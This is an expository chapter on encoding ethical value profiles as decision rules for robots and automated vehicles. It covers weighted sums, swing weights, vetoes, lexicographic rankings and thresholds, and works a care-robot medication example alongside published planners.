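
Sometimes a measure does not match its label. *MedConstBench* (2026), which tests language models' answers to medical ethics questions, scores each of the four principles on three criteria, all weighted equally. The criteria for beneficence are whether the answer aims to promote people's welfare, whether it gives concrete advice, and whether it supports that advice with guidelines or evidence. An answer that did nothing for anyone's welfare could still earn two-thirds of the marks for beneficence by being specific and well sourced. A user who raised the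 weight on beneficence would therefore mostly be asking for more concrete and better-supported advice.

### Counting the same thing twice

Adding a dimension can change the choice even when it adds no new moral reason. Take only safety and autonomy from the running example, with a weight of 0.5 each. Telling no one (A) and telling the nurse at once (B) then both total 0.60. Now add privacy, which here has exactly the same scores as autonomy, and weight all three equally:

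| Option | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy | Total with two dimensions | Total with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell no one | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B: notify at once | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Option A now wins clearly. If privacy is only another name for autonomy in this situation, adding a column for it gives the robot no new reason to stay silent. It only raises the weight of the same concern from one-half to two-thirds.

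This mistake is easy to make with borrowed frameworks. With equal weights on Schwartz's 10 classic values, universalism and hedonism get 10 percent each. The refined version splits universalism into tolerance, concern for others and concern for nature, but keeps hedonism as one value. With equal weights on all 19 values, universalism gets about 16 percent and hedonism about 5. Schwartz refined the list to measure values better, so this shift in weights doesn't reflect a change in anyone's priorities.

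Chaudhari's list has the same problem on a larger scale. Five of its 22 dimensions cover harm or risk (harm to others, harm to oneself, lives at risk, safety risk and collateral damage), while transparency is a single dimension. The testing constraints also include an assumed correlation of −0.8 between discrimination and fairness, so a biased option would usually lose points on both.

Two dimensions whose scores move together may still reflect separate concerns. A message to the nurse overrides the patient's wishes and also reveals a secret, and the patient may object to each. To test this, a designer can look for situations that affect one dimension much more than the other. For example, recording a sleeping patient who has agreed to the camera affects privacy much more than autonomy. If the patient would still mind the recording, privacy is a concern in its own right, and the extra weight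 may be justified. If not, the designer can keep both scores but split the original weight between them, giving 0.5 to safety and 0.25 each to autonomy and privacy. Both options then total 0.60 again.

When two dimensions overlap, splitting the weight between them is usually better than removing one. Chaudhari's smaller version merged fairness and discrimination, and it missed failures that the separate dimensions revealed.

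### Translating between frameworks

Stakeholders may use different frameworks. The clinic might think in terms of the four principles and the patient in terms of rights. Kim and colleagues built ValueFlow mainly to steer language models towards chosen values, but one of its components places Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, Ross's duties and human rights in one space.

The component is an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Kim and colleagues first sorted texts from six datasets into the categories of the relevant framework. Seven language models voted on each category, and people decided the unresolved cases.

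To connect the frameworks, they pooled all the texts, grouped similar ones into about 500 clusters, and had GPT-4.1 summarize each cluster in a neutral sentence. Removing small clusters and duplicates left 274 sentences as the shared *anchors*, such as "Telling a lie to protect someone's emotions." They then trained the model in two stages, first to keep related categories within a framework close together, then to pull texts from every framework towards their anchors.

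The resulting map looks sensible. Care, from moral foundations theory, lies near Ross's duty of beneficence, and fairness, justice and reciprocity form a small group. A designer could use the map to translate a stakeholder's words into another framework's terms, or to find pairs of dimensions that may count the same thing twice.

However, texts that are close in meaning can still differ morally. The anchor "Sacrificing someone to save others" summarizes a cluster that includes giving one's own life to save children from a burning church and sacrificing teammates to win a game. Most people would admire the first and might condemn the second. The texts are close because both are about sacrifice, but the anchor leaves out who is sacrificed and whether they chose it, which are the details that matter most. The map also doesn't show whether a right should override a duty, because that is a moral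 question and the map only shows where each one sits relative to the other.

ValueFlow rates how strongly a text supports or opposes a value, from −10 to 10, but Kim and colleagues calibrate this scale separately for each value and warn against comparing intensities across values. A 5 for benevolence and a 5 for security may not be equally strong, so a system cannot simply multiply the ratings by a profile's weights and add them up.

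## Weights and the weighted sum

The reminder robot's totals so far all come from one formula. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this additive model the one that decision analysts use most often. For an option *a*, the total is

V(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is the option's score on dimension *i*, *w*ᵢ is that dimension's weight, and Σ stands for the sum over all dimensions. In the running example, the patient's total for telling no one is 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.84. The full results are:

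| Stakeholder | A: tell no one | B: notify at once | C: wait an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | **0.84** | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Clinic | 0.44 | **0.76** | 0.50 |
| Daughter | 0.56 | **0.64** | 0.50 |

The robot stays silent under the patient's profile and tells the nurse under the other two. Waiting never ranks first, although it ranks second under the patient's and the clinic's profiles.

### How far a weight can move

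The autonomy and privacy scores are identical in this example, so the choice depends only on the safety weight. If that weight is *s*, option A totals 1 − 0.8*s* and option B totals 0.2 + 0.8*s*. The totals are equal at *s* = 0.5. The robot tells no one if *s* is lower and tells the nurse if it is higher.

The clinic's weight of 0.70 and the patient's 0.20 are both far from the point where the robot's decision changes, so moderate errors in them would not affect it. The daughter's 0.55 is close enough that if she had said 0.49 on another day, the robot would have kept the refusal secret.

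This calculation is a one-weight *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst varies one weight, keeps the others in the same proportion to each other, and notes where the winner changes. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, applies it to a buyer who scores five houses on price, closeness to the city centre, character and size. A good all-rounder wins when closeness has 32 percent of the weight. Morton's scores imply that it keeps winning as long as closeness has between 20 and 48 percent, so using 30 percent instead of 32 would not change the buyer's choice.

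Errors in the scores can matter as much as errors in the weights. With the daughter's weights, A overtakes B if A's safety score rises from 0.2 to 0.35. Small errors can also combine to change the result, which changing one number at a time would not reveal. For the daughter, neither a safety weight of 0.52 nor a safety score of 0.27 for A would change the result alone, but both together would.

### A weight is an exchange rate

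A weight only determines how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another, so the clinic's safety weight of 0.70 does not measure how important safety is in general. The clinic's weight for autonomy is 0.20, so a gain of 0.1 in safety makes up for a loss of 0.35 in autonomy. For the patient, whose weights for safety and autonomy are 0.20 and 0.50, the same gain makes up for a loss of only 0.04.

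These rates mean nothing until someone defines 0 and 1 on each scale. Morton considers it ill-formed to ask whether saving money or saving lives is more important. A well-formed question would be how much to pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average. Parnell and Trainor likewise point out that "importance weights" have no mathematical definition. A proper weight, which analysts call a *swing weight*, reflects the value of moving from the bottom of a scale to the top. If the range of a scale shrinks, its weight has to shrink too. People who supply weights often forget this, as a later section describes.

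Suppose the refused medicine is only a vitamin. Missing it does little harm, so the safety scores are 0.90 for telling no one, 1.00 for telling the nurse and 0.95 for waiting. The other scores and the clinic's weights stay the same. Telling no one now wins by 0.93 to 0.76, which seems right, because a small gain in safety hardly justifies revealing the patient's secret.

Now suppose a programmer rescales every dimension so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1, as is common when preparing data. Telling no one gets 0 for safety and 1 for both autonomy and privacy, and telling the nurse gets the reverse. With the same weights, telling the nurse wins by 0.70 to 0.30, because the rescaling makes a missed vitamin count as much as a missed heart drug.

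The programmer can repair this by multiplying each weight by the range its dimension had before the stretching. The clinic's weights become 0.07, 0.16 and 0.08, or about 0.23, 0.52 and 0.26 after dividing by their total so that they add up to 1 again. Telling no one then wins, as it did at first.

Without that repair, even an option that nobody would choose can affect the result. Adding an option that scored 0 on everything would make the stretched scores the same as the original ones, and the option of telling no one would win again. A profile should therefore fix the meaning of 0 and 1 in advance, for example by defining a safety score of 0 as a life-threatening outcome, whatever options are available.

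### When adding is legitimate

A weighted sum represents a person's preferences only under certain conditions. The main one is *preferential independence*. Morton's practical test for it is whether the person can judge how good a result is on one dimension without knowing the result on another.

The exact version for two dimensions is the *Reidemeister condition*. Suppose two different gains in safety, S₁ and S₂, each exactly make up for a loss of privacy, P₁. If S₁ also exactly makes up for another loss of privacy, P₂, then S₂ must do so too. A weighted sum always meets this condition because it gives each gain and loss a fixed value, so if S₁ = P₁, S₂ = P₁ and S₁ = P₂, then S₂ = P₂. Morton reports that, under some technical assumptions, any preferences that meet the condition fit some weighted sum.

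A weighted sum can misrepresent ordinary preferences when the value of one attribute depends on another. Morton imagines a buyer who values a large house if it is cheap, because there is money left for parties, but who sees only extra cleaning if it is expensive. Health economists avoid a similar problem by measuring the benefit of a treatment in *quality-adjusted life years*, the length of life multiplied by a factor for its quality. Adding the two would assign value to excellent health that lasted no time.

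Consent causes the same difficulty in ethics. Suppose a profile has one dimension for secrecy (whether anyone learns of the refusal) and one for consent (whether the patient has agreed that the nurse may know). The loss of secrecy should count heavily against telling the nurse if the patient has not agreed, and not at all if the patient has. A weighted sum subtracts the same amount for the lost secrecy in both cases. Any weight above 0 on secrecy penalizes the robot for sending a message the patient agreed to, and a weight of 0 ignores the breach when the patient has not agreed.

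The usual remedy is to merge the two dimensions. In Morton's example, a buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but gains little extra from having both, so the analyst replaces them with one dimension for places to exercise. A care robot could similarly have one dimension for information it passes on without the patient's consent. Merging solves the mathematical problem, but it moves the moral judgement about consent from the weights to the grounding, where stakeholders are less likely to see it.

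A second condition is that differences between scores must be meaningful. An improvement from 0.2 to 0.6 should matter to the person twice as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. Raw measurements seldom meet this condition. For Morton's buyer, a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth 50 points, while a cut of the same size from £160,000 to £120,000 is worth only about 30. Similarly, a program that lowers a safety score by the same amount for each hour a dose is late breaks the condition if the first hour is harmless and the twelfth is dangerous.

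The scores must also account for uncertainty. An even chance of a safety score of 0 or 1 has the same average as a certain 0.5, but a cautious daughter may much prefer the certain 0.5. Morton's scores measure preferences between known outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, he says, analysts need a related method that derives the scores from choices between gambles. Robots seldom know exactly what will follow from an action, so uncertainty affects most of their choices.

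### A compromise that no weights select

Option C, waiting an hour, is undominated. Telling no one is better for autonomy and privacy but worse for safety, while telling the nurse at once is better for safety but worse for the other two. A reasonable person might well prefer to wait, since waiting gives the patient some time and still brings help.

Yet C loses under every weighting. It scores 0.5 on everything and the weights add up to 1, so its total is always 0.50. The totals of A and B, 1 − 0.8*s* and 0.2 + 0.8*s*, add up to 1.20, so at least one of them is always 0.60 or more.

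A graph shows why no weights make C the winner. Safety is on the horizontal axis and autonomy on the vertical one; privacy has the same scores as autonomy, so two axes are enough. A is at (0.2, 1.0), B at (1.0, 0.2) and C at (0.5, 0.5). All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. The winner is the last option this line touches as it moves away from the origin with its slope fixed. The segment from A to B passes through (0.6, 0.6), and C lies between the origin and this segment. Whatever its slope, the line therefore passes C before it reaches the last of A and B. Morton notes that, in general, an option can be inefficient, meaning that no weights make it the winner, even if no other option dominates it.

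The point (0.6, 0.6) is also the average result of tossing a coin to decide between A and B. In this sense, a weighted sum rejects C because a coin toss would do better on average. That is a good reason if the same people face the choice thousands of times and their gains and losses even out, but a weak one for a patient who faces it once and would get one extreme or the other.

This limit also applies to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the agent's reward at each step is a weighted sum with one component for each value. If a designer trained such an agent on the running example and gradually raised the safety weight, its best behaviour would jump from silence to an immediate message at 0.5. It would never learn to wait, because at every weight one of the alternatives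 earns more reward.

The same formula would misdescribe people who want the robot to wait. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a group's weights from comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Suppose a group ranks waiting first, silence second and telling the nurse at once last. The best weights can reproduce only two of the three comparisons, and they rank silence first. A designer who wants the robot to be able to choose C needs a different kind of rule, such as those in the next section.

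### A weighted planner for automated vehicles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) uses a weighted sum to distribute risk in traffic. Geisslinger's later doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), illustrates the problem with a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the truck reduces the risk to the car's passengers but increases the risk to the cyclist.

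At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. It excludes paths above the maximum acceptable risk unless all of them exceed it, then picks the path with the lowest cost, a score where lower is better.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change that person's speed, which depends on the masses involved. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the formula gives the cyclist about 94 percent of the change in speed and the car about 6 percent. The researchers fitted the harm model to American crash data, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

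In the thesis, the cost of the risks on a path is

J = *w*_B·J_B + *w*_E·J_E + *w*_M·J_M − (*w*_B/*n*)·J_R

where *n* is the number of road users and the four terms are:

- **J_B (Bayes principle):** the average risk of all road users.
- **J_E (equality):** the average difference in risk between two road users.
- **J_M (maximin):** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ.
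- **J_R (responsibility):** the sum of everyone's risks, each multiplied by that person's responsibility for the danger, from 0 to just under 1.

The planner adds further costs for comfort and for progress towards the destination.

The principles can rank options differently. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option gives one person a 50 percent chance of the greatest possible harm and leaves the other safe. The second gives both people a 50 percent chance of a harm of 0.6. The first option has the lower average risk (0.25 against 0.30), but the second is better under equality and maximin. If γ is 1, the weighted sum favours the first option only if average risk has more than about 89 percent of the weight.

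The responsibility term reduces how much a person's risk counts. If someone has a responsibility of 0.3, their risk counts at 70 percent in the average. The formula printed in 2022 does not divide this term by *n*. With ten road users, this person's risk would add one-tenth of its value to the average but subtract three-tenths through the responsibility term, so the car could lower this part of the cost by endangering them. Geisslinger discusses this problem in the thesis, where the formula includes the division.

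The maximin term has a scaling problem like the one in the vitamin example. Risks in traffic are tiny because collisions are unlikely; in the thesis, the car's own average risk under the mixed planner is about 0.00003. The maximin term leaves out probability, so without a correction it would far outweigh the others. The exponent γ brings it into a similar range. If γ were 8, a harm of 0.3 would become about 0.00007, but a harm of 0.6 would become about 0.017, which is 256 times as large. The exponent therefore also determines how much more a severe injury counts than a moderate one.

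In the first tests, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the principles equal weights. The thesis instead uses weights from an online survey of 247 people, mostly men and mostly German, with 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The survey questions used harm without the exponent, so the step from 0.6 to 1.0 counted as 0.4. The planner applies the same 0.35 to the rescaled maximin term, so the car makes a different trade-off from the one the participants expressed.

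The survey also covered only how to divide risk between people. Geisslinger set the weight of risk against speed and lane position by experiment. That weight determines how much the car delays its trip to make everyone safer, and it could affect more people than the division of risk does.

### What the simulations found

Both studies used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were deliberately dangerous situations that researchers had written by hand. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility term. The thesis gives the total harm from all accidents for six versions of the planner:

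| What the planner minimizes | Own car | All others | Pedestrians, cyclists etc. (part of "all others") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| The weighted mix | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No cost for risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

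Compared with the selfish version, the weighted mix reduced harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people by 56 percent. Total harm fell by only 2 percent because the planner mostly moved harm from one group to another. Harm to the car itself rose from 8.97 to 9.48, and harm to people in other vehicles from 3.16 to 4.23. The researchers intended this shift, but whether it is fairer is a moral question.

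The case for mixing several principles is weaker. Minimizing average risk alone led to less total harm than the mix and almost the same harm to vulnerable people. Minimizing the greatest harm alone was nearly as bad as ignoring risk, presumably because it avoids very unlikely disasters by accepting more likely accidents. Geisslinger and colleagues caution that the simulations produced few accidents, so a difference as small as that between 14.90 and 15.21 may be due to chance. TUM (2023), where they developed the planner, announced that it would next be tested on the road in the university's research vehicle, EDGAR.

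### Later work on the planner

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticized the planner's use of ethical principles. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarize the objection as being that some of the principles are out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. The principles can conflict, but this doesn't undermine the planner, since conflict is the reason a designer needs weights. The objection about context is more serious. The maximin principle, for example, comes from John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not a single overtaking manoeuvre.

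*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses the planner's first three terms to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent earns rewards for ordinary good driving, but its expected ethical cost must stay below a limit. During training, the program adjusts a multiplier on that cost according to how far the agent exceeds the limit. The multiplier weights ethical cost against driving rewards, but the designer sets the limit and training determines the weight.

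Li and Okhrin tested the agent on 75 recorded traffic scenarios it had not seen before. The average risk to others was 0.071 with the strictest limit, 0.158 with the ethical cost built into the reward as a fixed penalty, and 0.398 with no ethical cost. These results favour the limit, although they varied widely between scenarios and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap. The agent's ordinary reward also contains a moral weight. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, although Li and Okhrin describe their ethical cost as treating all road users equally.

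Tolksdorf and colleagues object to the planner's scores more than to its weights. They argue that it estimates risk only from the car's point of view. With its full view of the scene, a car may calculate that overtaking through another driver's blind spot is safe, but the manoeuvre may not look safe to the other driver, who cannot predict what the car will do. They also write, mistakenly, that the planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt; its harm formula depends on both parties' masses.

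Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner averages the risk as the car sees it and the risk as each other road user would see it. In 683 simulated scenarios, this lowered the risk to others by 8 to 22 percent compared with a planner that used only the car's view, and raised the car's own risk by 7 to 9 percent. Giving all the weight to the others' view put the car at much greater risk without consistently making the others much safer. The researchers had to assume how uncertain the other drivers were, because models of what other drivers expect from an automated car are still at an early stage.

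## Priorities, thresholds and vetoes

In a weighted sum, gains on some values can offset a loss on another. Suppose the refused medicine is so vital that telling no one scores 0 on safety, which stands for a life-threatening outcome. With the patient's weights, telling no one still totals 0.80, only 0.04 less than before, and telling the nurse totals 0.36, so the robot keeps the secret. More weight on safety would fix this case, but with any safety weight below 1, large enough gains elsewhere can still make up for some loss of safety.

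Other kinds of rule can block such trades. With the original scores, they lead to these choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Safety strictly first | B: notify at once |
| Autonomy strictly first | A: tell no one |
| Safety at least 0.4, then the most autonomy | C: wait an hour |
| Highest score on the worst dimension | C: wait an hour |
| Veto if safety is below 0.4, then the patient's weights | C: wait an hour |
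| The same veto, then the clinic's or the daughter's weights | B: notify at once |

### Vetoes

The clinic's existing veto covers only unconscious patients. Adding a veto on any option with a safety score below 0.4 would remove option A. The patient's weights would then favour waiting over telling the nurse at once, by 0.50 to 0.36. No set of weights could select C while A was available, but without A, C would win whenever safety had less than 0.375 of the weight.

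A veto can also remove every option. If the patient is unconscious and the robot has lost its connection, no available option calls for help, so the clinic's veto rules them all out. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for nuTonomy's self-driving cars that avoids this problem. The system never rules out an outcome, because a car that faces only terrible outcomes still has to choose the least terrible one.

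Each of their rules therefore measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. A naive rule for a 45 km/h speed limit would give 0 to a car that stays below the limit and 1 to any other. Once a car has to break that rule, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. A better rule multiplies the time spent above the limit by the highest excess speed. A care robot's veto could work the same way, so that a robot without a connection picks the option that comes closest to getting help, such as sounding an alarm.

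### Strict rankings

A *strict ranking*, or lexicographic order, compares options on the most important dimension first and looks at the next one only if they tie, just as dictionaries order words letter by letter. In one of Censi and colleagues' simplified examples, avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the right side of a double line, so the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle.

The ranking by Censi and colleagues is another harsh example. It puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerving into oncoming traffic. Taken literally, the ranking would also have the car accept a fatal crash caused by someone else to avoid a scrape for which it was at fault.

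One rule in the table puts safety strictly first. Under that rule, the robot in the running example would still notify the nurse at once if waiting an hour scored 0.99 on safety instead of 0.5, giving up 0.3 of autonomy and 0.3 of privacy for 0.01 of safety. Estimated scores seldom tie exactly, so a strict ranking of three dimensions will usually behave like a profile with only the top one. The problem is smaller for driving rules, because many paths comply fully with a rule and tie at 0.

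Censi and colleagues relax strict ranking in two ways. Designers can combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum, which allows trade-offs within a level but not between levels. A *rulebook*, their name for a set of ranked rules, can also leave two rules unranked relative to each other. If safety and autonomy were unranked in this way, the rulebook would not order options A, B and C at all. Censi and colleagues think this freedom is useful to engineers, who add priorities until the car's behaviour is settled. That makes sense for details that don't matter to anyone, but here it would leave a programmer to decide the central moral question.

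### How closely weights can imitate a ranking

With a finite set of options, sufficiently unequal weights reproduce any strict ranking. The clinic's weights already do this in the running example. Ranking by safety alone gives the order B, C, A, as do the clinic's totals of 0.76, 0.50 and 0.44. Any safety weight above 0.625 would give the same order if the autonomy and privacy scores stayed the same.

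To guarantee the result whatever the other scores are, the safety weight must be above 1/(1 + *δ*), where *δ* is the smallest possible gap between two different safety scores. The same formula gives the weight of 0.99 in the earlier example of a theory that puts autonomy first.

On a continuous scale there is no smallest gap, and the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that the difficulty goes beyond weighted sums. No function that gives each option a single real number can represent a strict ranking of two continuous dimensions. The proof is short:

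1. Suppose there were such a function *U*, with safety ranked before autonomy. For each safety score *s*, an option with full autonomy is better than one with none, so *U*(*s*, 1) is greater than *U*(*s*, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval.
2. A higher safety score beats a lower one whatever the autonomy scores, so the intervals for different safety scores never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so each safety score would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

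Computers store scores to a limited number of digits, so a designer can in principle get round the theorem, but practical difficulties remain. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) studies weighted sums whose lower-priority weights shrink step by step towards zero. The sum eventually ranks any given pair of options correctly, but in general no single step is late enough to rank every pair correctly. Very unequal weights also make the usual optimization software unstable.

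The standard alternative is to optimize the top rule first, then the second without worsening the first, and so on. This can get stuck in a poor solution because the lower rules have no effect while the top one is being optimized. Penlington and colleagues instead start with moderately unequal weights and make them more unequal during the search. This did better than the standard method in their driving test. However, they prove only that it approaches points where small changes no longer improve the top rule.

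### Thresholds

With a threshold, an option must score well enough on one dimension, and another dimension then decides among the options that pass. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) considers this for agents that learn to pursue several goals at once, provided a moral goal need only be fulfilled "well enough". With a safety threshold of 0.4, waiting and telling the nurse both pass, and waiting is chosen because it scores higher on autonomy.

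The result depends on where the threshold lies. At 0.2 or below, the robot tells no one. Above 0.2 and up to 0.5, it waits, and above 0.5, it notifies the nurse at once. Stakeholders may find a threshold easier to discuss than a weight because they can ask directly how much danger is tolerable.

The drawback of a threshold is that it creates a sharp jump, as the cut-offs in Bond's sample module do. With the threshold at 0.4, raising the safety estimate for silence from 0.39 to 0.40 changes the robot's choice from waiting to telling no one. Several thresholds together may also rule out every option. If safety and autonomy both had to reach 0.6, all three options would fail. The designer then needs a fallback, such as choosing the option with the smallest total shortfall. Waiting has a total shortfall of 0.2 (0.1 on each dimension) and the other two options have 0.4 each, so the robot would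 wait.

Another way to soften a strict ranking is to treat nearly equal scores as ties, but this can make the preferences circular. For example, three new options might have safety scores of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42 and autonomy scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If safety differences of up to 0.05 count as ties, the second option beats the first on autonomy, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third on safety, so every option loses to another.

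*Fuzzy logic* replaces the sharp threshold with degrees. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies it to the Andersons' medication case. The robot rates the patient's mental condition and the severity of the illness from 0 to 10. It converts each rating into degrees, so an illness can be "high" in severity to a degree of 0.9. Rules written by experts then derive the risk of physical harm. If the risk is low, the robot accepts the patient's refusal; if it is medium, the robot tries again later; if it is high, the robot tries again now.

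In Dyoub and Lisi's worked example, severity is high to a degree of 0.9 and the mental condition is bad to a degree of 0.8. The program multiplies the smaller number by 0.9, the experts' confidence in the rule, so the risk is high to a degree of 0.72. This meets the experts' requirement of more than 0.7. A second check produced 0.64 and failed, so Dyoub and Lisi concluded that the model still contained errors.

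The robot must pick one of three actions, so a small change in the ratings can still alter what it does. The model also has no input for how much the patient values autonomy, so two patients with the same illness and mental condition would get the same treatment even if only one minded being asked again.

### The worst dimension

The *worst-dimension rule* picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores are 0.2 for telling no one, 0.2 for telling the nurse and 0.5 for waiting, so the robot waits. Unlike Geisslinger's maximin term, which protects the person who could suffer most, this rule compares options by the moral consideration on which each scores lowest.

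The rule needs no weights and works well in the earlier vitamin example, where telling no one has a lowest score of 0.90, so the robot respects the refusal. But it treats a 0.2 for safety as equal to a 0.2 for privacy, which builds a strong moral claim into the scales. It also ignores every score except an option's lowest, so an option that scores 0.51 on everything beats one that scores 0.50 on safety and 1.0 on both autonomy and privacy.

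### Rankings that change with the context

A patient might want autonomy to come first on ordinary days and safety to come first during a fever. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let a robot use a different strict ranking of objectives in each context. They also rank the contexts, for situations that belong to more than one. In their driving example, pedestrian safety comes first in busy urban areas and travel time comes first on the highway.

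Rankings that each make sense alone can fail when combined. Suppose a robot puts safety first in the kitchen and privacy first in the corridor. From the kitchen, it sets off through the corridor to check on the patient. In the corridor, it turns back to protect privacy, so it would move back and forth indefinitely.

Rustagi and colleagues' program looks for places from which the robot can never reach its goal. It then recalculates the plan for the lowest-ranked context involved, keeping the plans for higher-ranked contexts fixed, and includes higher-ranked contexts only if the problem persists. They tested it in simulation on an underwater robot that collects samples near coral, a warehouse robot and a taxi. The robots reached their goals in 88, 83 and 95 percent of trials without this repair, and in all trials with it.

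The program needs information about which context applies where. When it had to infer this from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert, its success rate fell slightly on the first two tasks, but it fell to 63 percent on the taxi task. A care robot that has to infer whether its patient has a fever would face a similar difficulty.

Ranking the contexts is a moral choice. In the warehouse, the context that protects human workers from inconvenience ranks last, so the program changes that context's plan first. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities often depend on experts' subjective judgement and have serious ethical implications.

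### Ranks that the robot adds up

For the shopping-mall robot described earlier, Reichert and colleagues define a profile as a set of partial orders, one for each context, over statements such as "give precedence to elderly people". A partial order records which statements rank higher than others but not by how much.

The robot decides through a process called self-negotiation, arguing for each user in turn. When Bob interrupts Alice, the robot first makes an offer for Bob that mentions only his age. It evaluates this offer with Alice's profile, where his age counts for 2 and her own full request for 7, so it rejects the offer. If it then makes an offer for Alice that mentions her child, it uses Bob's profile, where the child counts for 5 and his own request for 4. It accepts this offer, and Alice keeps the robot without it having to mention her urgency.

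Each further offer reveals one more condition, but only inside the robot, so the users learn nothing about each other. If the negotiation fails, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies override the negotiation at any time.

Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 pairs twice, so that each user in a pair interrupted the other once. All 90 outcomes matched those they had worked out by hand from the same profiles. This confirms that the program follows its rules, but real users might still find the outcomes unfair. The outcome for each pair was the same whoever interrupted, so a first-come rule, which would favour the user the robot was already serving, was apparently never needed in these tests. Decisions took about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second to initialise the second user's data.

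The robot adds up the ranks in a profile, so they work as weights, even though the profile's definition suggests they are only ordinal. Alice gives a rank of 2 to elderly people, 2 to disabled people and 3 to people in urgency. Someone who is elderly and disabled therefore gets 4 and takes priority over someone in urgency, who gets 3. If she lowered both 2s to 1, the order of her six statements would stay the same, but the total would fall to 2 and the person in urgency would come first. Alice should know when she chooses the ranks that their sizes matter as well as their order.

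### Weights on facts instead of principles

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) assigns weights only to facts and gives principles none in advance. Its program builds arguments from principles and facts and records which arguments attack which principles. The weights of the facts determine the strength of each attack.

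They also use the medication case, but their robot chooses whether to give the medicine. The risk to the patient has a weight of 7 out of 10 and the refusal a weight of 9. The argument for giving the medicine combines the risk with the principle of beneficence. The argument against combines the refusal with respect for autonomy. Giving the medicine despite the refusal attacks autonomy, and withholding it despite the risk attacks beneficence. An attack is only as strong as the weakest fact behind it, so both attacks have a strength of 7.

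A user can set an *inconsistency budget*, the strength of attack they are willing to ignore. With a budget of 0, the program returns two consistent positions: act beneficently and give the medicine, or respect autonomy and withhold it. With a budget of 7, it can also keep both principles, but it then supports both giving and withholding the medicine. In that case, the argument for giving it has a weight of 7 and the argument against has a weight of 9. The program therefore ranks withholding it slightly higher, and a human may overrule this.

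The final comparison treats one point of risk as equal to one point of reluctance, which sets an exchange rate between beneficence and autonomy that nobody wrote into a profile. The result is also sensitive to the risk estimate. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with a severity of 0.9 and a reduction in mental capacity of 0.8. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two readings give a risk of 0.95, which would shift the recommendation towards giving the medicine. The reduced capacity affects only the estimate of risk and does not lower the weight of the refusal, although many clinicians would think that it should.

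### A one-in-a-million chance

The clinic's veto applies if the patient is unconscious, but the robot can never be certain whether they are. A patient asleep in an armchair may have a one-in-a-million chance of being unconscious. If any chance above zero triggers the veto, the robot has to call for help every time the patient naps.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out the implications of their "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every option without that chance. Someone who accepts the axiom first compares options by their probability of such an outcome, and considers everything else only if those probabilities are equal.

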